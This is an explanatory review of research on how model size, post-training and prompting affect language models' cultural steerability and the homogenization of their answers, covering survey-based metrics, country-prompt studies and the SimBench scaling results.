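# Does Scaling Make Language Models More Culturally Steerable or More Homogenized?

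## What scaling, steerability and homogenization mean and how they are measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train these models on huge collections of text, mostly from the internet, with far more from some countries and languages than others. This raises practical questions about culture. If a user asks how people in Japan or Nigeria would answer a question, can the model give something close to their real answers? If the user names no country, whose answers does the model give, and does it give the same ones every time? Both behaviors could change as models grow, and not necessarily in the same direction.

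### How a model is trained

Training first produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. The institute trained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on another 100 billion chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on a set of long documents.

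Post-training for the Olmo 3 assistants has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate good responses to sample prompts. In preference optimization, it is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, which makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training rewards those that score well, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. None of these steps adds parameters, so a 32-billion-parameter base model and the assistant built from it are the same size. Any difference in how varied their answers are therefore comes from post-training rather than size.

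### Three meanings of scaling

The most informative comparison is between small and large models of the same family, which comes close to isolating the effect of size but doesn't fully do so. For example, Google's Gemma 3 comes in versions with roughly 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which share most of their design and training method. But according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest version was trained on 14 trillion tokens and the smallest on 2 trillion. All of them were also trained by distillation, which means learning to copy the output probabilities of another model, the "teacher". This might make the small versions resemble the large ones more than they would if each had learned from text alone.

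Other studies compare successive commercial releases, such as GPT-4 with GPT-5. This is much weaker evidence about size, because a new release usually brings new data and new post-training, and may not even be bigger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and put more effort into post-training a smaller model. By contrast, Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's training run as the largest in OpenAI's history. Outsiders usually can't correct for these differences. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Google and four other developers no points for basic model information, a category that includes size.

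Some researchers also count reasoning time as scaling. Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often allow them more or fewer steps. This changes the computation per answer but not the model's parameters. A fair test gives the same model different amounts of reasoning. Comparing Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length, with Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, would not isolate the effect of reasoning time, because the two models also differ in post-training.

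### Defaults and steerability

A model's default is the answer it gives when the prompt names no culture, country or persona. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variety in model output, cites several studies in which default answers were closest to the norms of the United States and of English-speaking Protestant countries.

Cultural steerability is how close a model's answers come to a named group's real answers when the prompt asks for that group. It is separate from the model's default, the views it expresses when no group is named. A model with a strongly American default may still be highly steerable, just as a pollster from Ohio may hold very Ohioan opinions and still know Egyptian opinion well.

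Steerability also covers more than one skill. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), which sorts more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, distinguishes predicting how a population answers a values survey from behaving in line with that population's values. To test survey prediction, a researcher can ask the model what share of a group would say yes (estimation), or have it answer many times as a member of the group and count the answers (emulation). The two methods can give different results for the same model.

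### Measuring opinions

To tell whether a model has moved toward a country's real answers, researchers usually compare its answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people about politics, religion, family, work and similar subjects. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, the survey has covered over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population since 1981. No single round covers all of them. The seventh covered 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. The target in that round was an effective sample of 1,200 adults per country, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. With 1,200 respondents, a yes/no question that splits a country evenly has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points, so a model that differs from the survey result by 2 points may still match the country's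 true figure.

An opinion distribution is the share of a population that chooses each answer to a question. If 80% of a country says yes and 20% says no, the distribution is 80/20. Researchers can get the same kind of distribution from a model by sampling its answer many times, reading the probabilities it assigns to each option, or asking it to state percentages.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread. If *pᵢ* is the share that chooses answer *i*, then

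H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a yes/no question, entropy runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the population splits 50/50. An 80/20 split and a 20/80 split both have an entropy of 0.72, because entropy measures how much people disagree, regardless of which side is ahead.

For the distance between two distributions, many studies use total variation distance (TVD). If *P* is the human distribution and *Q* the model's, then

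TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no answers in common. With only two options, such as yes and no, the distance is the difference between the two shares answering yes, so 80/20 and 20/80 are 0.60 apart. One weakness is that TVD ignores the order of the options. On a ten-point scale, moving a group's answers from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving them from 1 to 10. Some benchmarks rescale the distance into a score. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), for example, assigns 0 to an even spread over the options and 100 to a perfect match.

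### Three kinds of homogenization

Homogenization is a loss of variety in answers, and whether that is bad depends on the question. Dhingra points out that everyone should get the same answer about the capital of France. Sameness is a problem when a question has many good answers or when people disagree about it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures two kinds of homogenization. Intra-model repetition is when one model gives nearly the same reply each time it is asked the same thing, and inter-model homogeneity is when models from different companies give similar replies. To measure both, the paper converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity over pairs of responses.

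A model can also homogenize the groups it portrays, either across countries or within them. When it answers as Kenyans, Koreans and Danes, it may give roughly the same answers for all three, or it may give every Korean the answer most typical of Koreans. Measuring only the distance between countries can miss the second failure, because a model that stereotypes each country keeps the countries far apart while erasing the disagreement within them.

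The choice of measure matters a lot. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a score that approaches 1 when answers from two different models are about as similar as two answers from one model. The score was 0.905 for meaning but only 0.341 for shared wording, so the models were expressing similar content in different words. Similarity scores also need a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that a fair one is the similarity between responses to the same prompt that express truly different ideas, because any two replies to a prompt about time, for example, will share some vocabulary.

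### A worked example

In an invented example, a survey asks a yes/no question in two countries of equal size. In Country A, 80% of respondents say yes, and in Country B, 30% do, so the distance between the two countries' answers is 0.50. A small and a large model from the same family then answer the question many times, first with no country named and then as someone from each country.

| Model and prompt | Yes/no | Distance to A | Distance to B | Entropy |
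|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, default | 55/45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Small, told Country A | 60/40 | 0.20 | – | 0.97 |
| Small, told Country B | 50/50 | – | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Large, default | 90/10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Large, told Country A | 85/15 | 0.05 | – | 0.61 |
| Large, told Country B | 40/60 | – | 0.10 | 0.97 |

The distance between the large model's default and Country B, for instance, is ½(|0.90 − 0.30| + |0.10 − 0.70|) = 0.60.

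The large model is clearly more steerable. Naming the country cuts its average distance from 0.35 to 0.075, while the small model's falls only from 0.25 to 0.20. But part of the large model's improvement comes from its poor starting point. Measuring only the improvement would favor models with lopsided defaults, so it helps to look at the final distance as well.

The large model is also more uniform by default. If a user asks it the question twice, the chance of getting the same answer both times is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, compared with about 51% for the small model. Two random residents of Country A would agree 68% of the time, so a faithful model of Country A should repeat itself that often. The large model repeats itself more, and its default answers lean toward Country A's and are far from Country B's.

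The small model's default answers match the two countries pooled together, but this doesn't show that it represents people better, because a model that picked almost at random would give much the same figures. When the prompt names a country, the small model's answers for the two countries are only 0.10 apart, compared with 0.45 for the large model and 0.50 in reality. A bigger model can therefore give less varied default answers while keeping more of the difference between the groups it portrays.

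### Countries and languages as stand-ins for culture

The example treats each country as one culture, as many real studies do. *CultureMINE* found that researchers who build cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies like this than on social science frameworks. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) examined 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality to mark cultural boundaries.

There are decent reasons to use country as a proxy for culture. Schools, laws and media mostly stop at national borders, surveys report results by country, and it's hard to name another unit with comparable data. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue that the proxy works only if values are similar within countries and differ between them. They pooled 558 studies and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lay within countries. They suggest that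 profession or social class may often distinguish cultures better than country does.

Country prompts can still be useful despite that figure, because countries can differ a great deal on average even when most of the variation in answers lies within them. In the invented example, the two countries are 50 points apart, a very wide gap, yet about 75% of the variation is within countries. The meta-analysis also covers only values in the framework of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Taras and colleagues allow that country might be the best stand-in for customs or language.

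A country label doesn't show who within the country holds which view. A model could match Country A's 80/20 split perfectly without capturing whether the 20% are rural, young or members of one religious minority. National borders can also divide a culture or group several together. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticizes one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

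Language is an even less precise proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A language label also tends to mean the standard variety, which leaves out dialect speakers. Its advantage is that every prompt has a language, whereas users often don't mention where they live or what they believe.

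### Two expectations about size

One expectation is that larger models will represent more cultures on request, because they can retain more of the uncommon material in their training text and usually follow instructions better, including instructions to answer as someone else. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tested whether responses suit Arabic culture and found that scores in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family rose from 1.98 at 0.8 billion parameters to 3.77 at 27 billion. The paper attributes this rise to richer knowledge together with better instruction-following, and notes that prompting alone could not produce the accuracy that came with size. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) likewise found that larger models in the older Qwen2.5 family mostly came closer to countries' real survey answers, though one small version was an exception.

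The rival expectation is that larger models will increasingly give the same answers. Developers train on much of the same web text, and larger models fit that text more closely, so they should resemble one another more. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, cites work by Huh and colleagues in which more capable models had more similar internal structures. However, similar internal structures don't guarantee similar opinions, and a model that fitted its data perfectly would reproduce minority views at the rate they occur in the text instead of always giving one answer.

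That collapse happens only if something pushes the common answers above their share. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that generative models amplify the dominant patterns in their data, and that post-training narrows the range further by tuning the model toward preferred responses. On this account, larger models learn the dominant patterns more easily, and tuning makes models less likely to depart from them. But much of the narrowing would then come from tuning, which developers also apply to small models.

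The two expectations are partly compatible, because the case for steerability concerns prompts that name a group, while the case for homogenization mostly concerns prompts that don't. Size may also matter little for some questions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared different sizes in three model families, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and found no consistent relation between size and how far the models endorsed limits on human rights principles. Persona prompts also shifted the answers in broadly similar ways at every size within a family, although the paper does not rule out effects in still larger models.

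## Asking a model to answer as someone from a given country

The simplest way to test cultural steerability is to name a country in the prompt and compare the model's answers with a survey of people who live there. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this with one of Anthropic's assistants in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 to 1.

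With no country in the prompt, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The team then asked how someone from each of six countries would respond. The answers shifted and generally became most similar to those of people in the named country.

Answers given under a country prompt could still be far from those of people in that country. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable". The model chose it 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked about a Russian. It chose "morally acceptable" for the Russian only 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians did. The country prompt moved the model from far too permissive to far too strict and removed most of the disagreement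 among Russians.

Durmus and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't show an effect of size. They compared versions of it with different amounts of training on human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

### The cultural map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which arranges countries by their values. They added the most recent model in a later version of the paper.

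The map comes from ten survey questions. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities and the qualities children should learn. To turn ten answers into two coordinates, researchers first standardize each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers along which respondents differ most, and then a second, uncorrelated combination. After rotating the two so that they are easier to interpret, they rescale them to fit the published map:

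x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values to secular ones, which put less weight on religion, authority and the traditional family. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the answers.

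A model can answer the same ten questions and get a position from the same weights. Its distance from a country is then the ordinary straight-line distance:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Tao and colleagues first told the models to answer as an average human being and then, for each of 107 countries and territories, as an average human being born and living there. They averaged the answers over ten wordings of the prompt, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try more than one.

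By default, all five models landed on the self-expression side of the map, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models varied more on the secular axis, but with no trend over time. Naming a country had these effects:

| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
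| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The average distances are a better guide to progress than the last column, which counts a tiny improvement the same as a huge one. People often cite that column, as "71 to 81%" for the three later models, but GPT-3 did better on it than GPT-4o. Naming the country cut the average distance by 12% for GPT-3 and 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but by 35 to 39% for the three later models. So steerability made one clear jump, at GPT-4, and changed little after it. OpenAI has not published enough about these models to tell whether size or training caused the jump.

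The averages also hide large differences between countries. With GPT-4o, the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The distances to Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by about as much. Part of this is unavoidable, because the model's default answers were already so close to Finland's that they had almost no room to improve. But a model that could follow the instruction and represent Finnish opinion accurately would have stayed roughly as close as it was.

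Another limit of this test is that Tao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so each simulated country is close to a single typical resident. A model could match a country's average perfectly while missing all the disagreement among its residents.

### Overshooting Japan

Geert Hofstede's questionnaire is another way to measure the same thing. Its 24 questions, mostly about work and daily life, produce six scores: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, masculinity (roughly, competitiveness), avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave it to eight models, first without naming a country and then asking them to answer as an average person from each of six countries. Each model completed it 50 times per condition. Luther and Brown calculate distance by adding up the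 differences on the six scores, so a distance of 240 means the model was off by an average of 40 points per score.

| Model | Default, distance to US | Default, distance to Japan | Told Japan, distance to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 195 | 111 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 245 | 221 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 255 | 253 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98 | 272 | 212 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52 | 252 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 | 217 | 158 |
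| Mistral Large | 192 | 179 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 181 | 144 | 174 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 started almost equally far from Japan's real scores. The Japanese prompt removed more than half of DeepSeek's distance and almost none of GPT-5's, even though GPT-5's answers changed a great deal. Its individualism score fell from 78 to −4 and its indulgence score from 84 to −11, on scales where real countries normally score between 0 and 100. Its masculinity score fell from 68 to 22, although Japan's real score is very high. GPT-5 responded to the prompt inaccurately, going too far on some scores and the wrong way on another, and its new errors were about as large as the old ones. This resembles the exaggerated Russian answers in GlobalOpinionQA.

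Japan was an unusually bad case for GPT-5. Over all six countries, the prompts cut GPT-5's total distance by 14%, compared with 6% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-4.1. (Luther and Brown report slightly larger percentages because they divide by the distance after prompting.) But GPT-4 still ended up much closer to the six countries than GPT-5, with a total distance of 668 against 1,006, because it started closer. The newer DeepSeek model had both a larger percentage reduction and a smaller final distance than the older one. Both have 671 billion parameters, so a larger parameter count can't explain the improvement.

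Oddly, when told to answer as a French person, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones, by an average of 72 points. The answers seem to reflect a general Western respondent, with little that is specifically French.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same questionnaire with ten models and 20 countries. The simulated countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, much closer to each other than the real countries are. This is homogenization between groups, and it makes the raw distance between simulated and real scores misleading. India, for example, looked well represented mainly because its real scores are close to the global average.

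To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divide a country's distance from the global average by the model's error for that country. Under their formula, a model that always gave the global average would score 1. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for most countries the models did worse than they would have by always giving the global average.

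The score tended to rise with model size, but the trend was loose and is weak evidence that size helps. The best model, GLM-4, had only 9 billion parameters, and the sizes of several commercial models were guesses.

### Frontier models in 2026

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests four newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 countries. The user either mentions being from a country, tells the model to answer as if it were from there, or asks how someone from there would answer. For questions with ordered options, the paper uses a distance that, unlike total variation distance, takes the order into account.

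Asking for a prediction worked best overall. It cut the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the real ones by 21%, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by about as much, but gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions. Qwen3-235B improved by 11% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 6%. Telling GPT-5.4 to answer as a local, which is closer to what Tao and colleagues did, cut its distance by only 9%.

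These lower figures aren't comparable with the 35% for GPT-4o, because Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question in each condition and compared it with a whole population. If a country splits 80/20 on a yes/no question, the best possible single answer is still 0.20 away, so even a perfectly informed model would have kept a good part of its distance from the population.

The pattern across countries matches the earlier studies better. The models improved most on places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and hardly at all on Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen3-235B got worse. The models did well on religion and badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, overstated Indians' trust in institutions and understated that of Chinese respondents. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries more easily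 than finer differences. This would explain why the models succeeded with Jordan and failed with France.

The most recent test also had the most favorable results. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) put the ten map questions to four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model was asked what share of a country's adults would choose each answer. The models generally placed the 40 countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but the placements tended to be several years out of date, and the models understated how much countries had changed. Some of the improvement over Tao and colleagues' results may come from asking models for percentages instead of asking them to answer as a resident, so it's hard to say how much the models themselves have improved.

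### Better prompts, and a rare comparison of sizes

The prompt might cause some of the remaining distance. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) tested this by using software to search for better country prompts. A "proposer" model writes candidate instructions, the model under test answers the ten map questions with each one, and the software keeps the instructions that bring the answers closest to the real countries. The researchers then tried the winning instructions on countries left out of the search.

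The table gives average distances on the map. The last column shows results from the more successful of two search methods, with the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss as the proposer.

| Model | No country | Hand-written prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
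| gpt-oss 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Optimizing the prompt helped four of the five models, and it helped Llama 4 greatly. Llama 4 looks half as steerable as Llama 3.3 with the hand-written prompt, but with the optimized one its answers match the real countries more closely than Llama 3.3's do with either prompt. A ranking of models by steerability can therefore depend heavily on which prompt the researcher uses.

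The last two rows are the best evidence here on size, because they compare two models from one family. The larger gpt-oss model has about six times as many parameters, but it started slightly farther from the average country, and the two were practically tied after either kind of prompt. Size did matter for the proposer, the model that writes the instructions. In all ten comparisons, instructions from the 120-billion-parameter proposer worked better than those from a 1-billion-parameter one, though sometimes only barely.

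The optimized instructions may suit these ten questions in particular, because Eren and colleagues tested them on new countries but not on new questions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) gives this concern some support. It found that asking commercial models to play members of a culture improved their scores on Hofstede's questionnaire but did not consistently improve their open-ended answers. The personas also resembled some subgroups of each country more than others, so a model asked to answer as "a person from Egypt" may answer like a particular kind of Egyptian.

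### Less Western, more steerable, or neither?

Newer models show little sign of a less Western default. Tao and colleagues found the same lean toward self-expression in every OpenAI model from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and Eren and colleagues found it in all five of the open models they tested. On Hofstede's questionnaire, default answers moved closer to those of the United States in both model families tested in more than one version. The distance fell from 195 to 87 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and from 98 to 52 between the two DeepSeek models.

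A model's country of origin doesn't seem to help much either. Luther and Brown found that the default answers of both DeepSeek models, which are Chinese, were farther from China's than from those of any of the other five countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked an American, a Polish and a Chinese model to play people of different ages and education levels from those three countries. None was best on its own country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst of all on Chinese people. It was by far the smallest of the three, which may partly explain this. Wedgwood and colleagues tested small models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting answers in its own language.

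Steerability has probably improved, but not steadily. It jumped with GPT-4 and rose from DeepSeek-V3 to V3.1, and the newest models on the map did well. But it did not improve from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 produced a caricature of Japan. Models have improved most clearly at moving a long way toward a country with very different values, and much less, if at all, at precisely matching countries close to the default.

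### How much of this comes from the questionnaire?

All of these conclusions assume that a model's survey answers are stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged this assumption using five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the presentation of 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer. This often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Even with optimized country prompts, the models gave erratic answers unlike those of real populations. These results don't necessarily contradict Eren and colleagues, since errors on individual questions can cancel out when ten answers are combined into two coordinates.

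Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, aimed the same criticism at the cultural map itself. They gave the ten questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, with no country named. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much the answer varies when the model gets the same prompt ten times, σ_prompt is how much it varies over 30 wordings in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and σ_culture is how much the average answer differs between models. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models, which happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o's default and the average country in Tao and colleagues' test.

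Larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-4o was above the threshold on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on two. The default also did not move in a consistent direction as size increased. In the Qwen2.5 family, the self-expression score was 2.72 at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.81 at 3 billion and 3.38 at 7 billion, while the secular score went from 3.77 to 3.96 to −0.60. The drop in the secular score at 7 billion is probably not noise, because the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models were among the steadiest in the test. Size, or something that changed with it, clearly affected the answers.

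Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed on the self-expression side of the map, despite differences in origin and size. They take this as a sign that the questionnaire, which has ten questions, all asked in English, produces part of the result. Training data could also explain it, because even Chinese developers use a lot of English text.

But the questionnaire itself may distort the results. GPT-4o and three other models always answered 10 when asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable homosexuality is. A country's position is an average of thousands of people who disagree, so a model that always picks the end of the scale can land beyond any real population. GPT-4o-mini's self-expression score was 6.05, against 3.66 for GPT-4o. Refusals also distort the map. Llama 3.1 8B wouldn't answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers,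 wouldn't answer the one on national pride, so neither got a position. AceGPT would have been the most useful test of whether training on another culture's text changes a model's default position.

The 42% figure is less damaging than it sounds. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, and on some questions those differences are small partly because the models agree. When the ratio is high, researchers can't reliably tell one model's answers from another's on that question, but they may still be able to tell a model's answers from Jordan's.

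The broad lean toward self-expression therefore holds across changes in the prompt's tone, at least for short survey questions in English, since it appeared in every model that could be placed. A claim that GPT-4o is "closest to Finland" is not reliable, because a friendlier prompt might well put it closest to another country. Nguyen and Ahmad didn't test country prompts, but the largest effects of those prompts probably hold across changes in tone too. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian moved it 3.7 units closer to Jordan, well beyond the largest shift from tone, and Wedgwood and colleagues found the same kind of improvement for Jordan with different models and mostly different questions. Small differences between successive models are much less reliable. After country prompting, GPT-4o was closer to the average country than GPT-4-turbo by only 0.20, and a change of tone could plausibly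 reverse that.

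## SimBench: predicting how groups answer, across 45 models

The studies of country prompts test only a few models each, and some use as few as ten questions, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size. For SimBench, Hu and colleagues combined 20 existing datasets into a test of whether a model can predict what share of a group will choose each answer to a question. They ran it on 45 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, including several families in three or more sizes. Much of the test consists of opinion surveys from outside the United States, though it wasn't designed specifically to measure culture.

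### What the models had to predict

The surveys include the European Social Survey, Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and the GlobalOpinionQA questions that Durmus and colleagues used. Other datasets record which of two gambles people choose, whom they think a self-driving car should spare, how funny they find a joke, or whether they can pick out the famous poets in a list of names. The participants come from more than 130 countries. About 28% of the data comes from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

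The benchmark has two parts. In the first, with 7,167 test cases, the model predicts the answers of a broad population, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the second, with 6,343 cases from five large surveys, it predicts the answers of people who share one characteristic, such as an age range or a religion. Hu and colleagues didn't combine characteristics, because groups such as "women aged 30 to 49" would often have been too small to give a reliable distribution of answers.

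The researchers asked post-trained models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. Base models don't reliably follow such instructions, so for those they used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. They also tried this method on post-trained models, but the scores were far worse and often below zero.

### How the score works

If *P* is the human distribution, *Q* the model's prediction and *U* an even spread over the options, the score is

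S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

Suppose that 70% of a group says yes to a question and 30% says no. A 50/50 guess is 0.20 away from the real distribution and scores 0. A model that predicts 80/20 is 0.10 away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.20) = 50. A model that predicts 95/5 is 0.25 away and scores −25. A model can therefore score below zero even when it correctly predicts the most popular answer, if it greatly overestimates how many people chose it.

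The formula is undefined when people divide evenly, because the denominator is then zero. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the distance between the human answers and an even spread, averaged over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.30, a 50/50 guess scores 100 when people are evenly divided, 33 when they split 70/30 and −50 when they split 95/5. The scores for even guesses average zero over a dataset, but a model can score high on divided questions just by spreading its answers evenly.

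### Larger models usually predict better

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Claude's predictions were on average 0.19 away from the human answers, compared with 0.35 for an even spread across the answer options. On a yes/no question, a distance of 0.19 is like misjudging the share of people who say yes by 19 percentage points. Ten models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, scored below zero.

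The table shows the scores for four families in several sizes. "Tuned" means the final post-trained version.

| Model | Parameters | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | – | 28.4 |
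| Gemma 3 | 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size adds a similar number of points. The tuned Llama models fit this well, gaining at a rate of about 18 points per tenfold increase between 8 and 70 billion parameters and about 16 between 70 and 405 billion. At the second rate, a model would have to be a hundred times larger than the biggest Llama to raise the score from 28 to 60 points.

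The other families fit less well. The tuned Qwen models gained 14 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only 7 more between 14 and 72 billion. Gemma gained nothing between 12 and 27 billion. The base version of Llama got slightly worse between 8 and 70 billion, possibly because the researchers compressed the 70-billion-parameter base models more heavily to save memory. When they compressed the small tuned Llama to the same level, its distance from the human answers grew by 0.01, equivalent to about 3 points.

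Tuned models gained much more from size than base models did. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, tuned Qwen's score rose by 21 points and base Qwen's by only 5. Some of this gap may come from the test's format, which requires models to give a group's opinions as percentages. Small models may be bad at this even when they have a rough sense of those opinions.

Post-training can also change the score substantially. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored −20.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.4 after preference optimization. That gain of about 30 points is slightly larger than Llama's gain from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

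*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) gives cleaner evidence about scale because its 85 models share one design and were trained on the same web text, with training computation varied over a hundredfold range. Predictions improved strongly with computation in all three areas tested: opinions, behavior and forecasts of change over time. These models are tiny by current standards, but the paper also tested 35 larger open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It concludes that scale will improve most simulations. Larger models did not get better at matching people's aversion to risk, for example. The paper also expects less reliable gains in domains with little training data, which could matter a lot for cultures that produce little online text.

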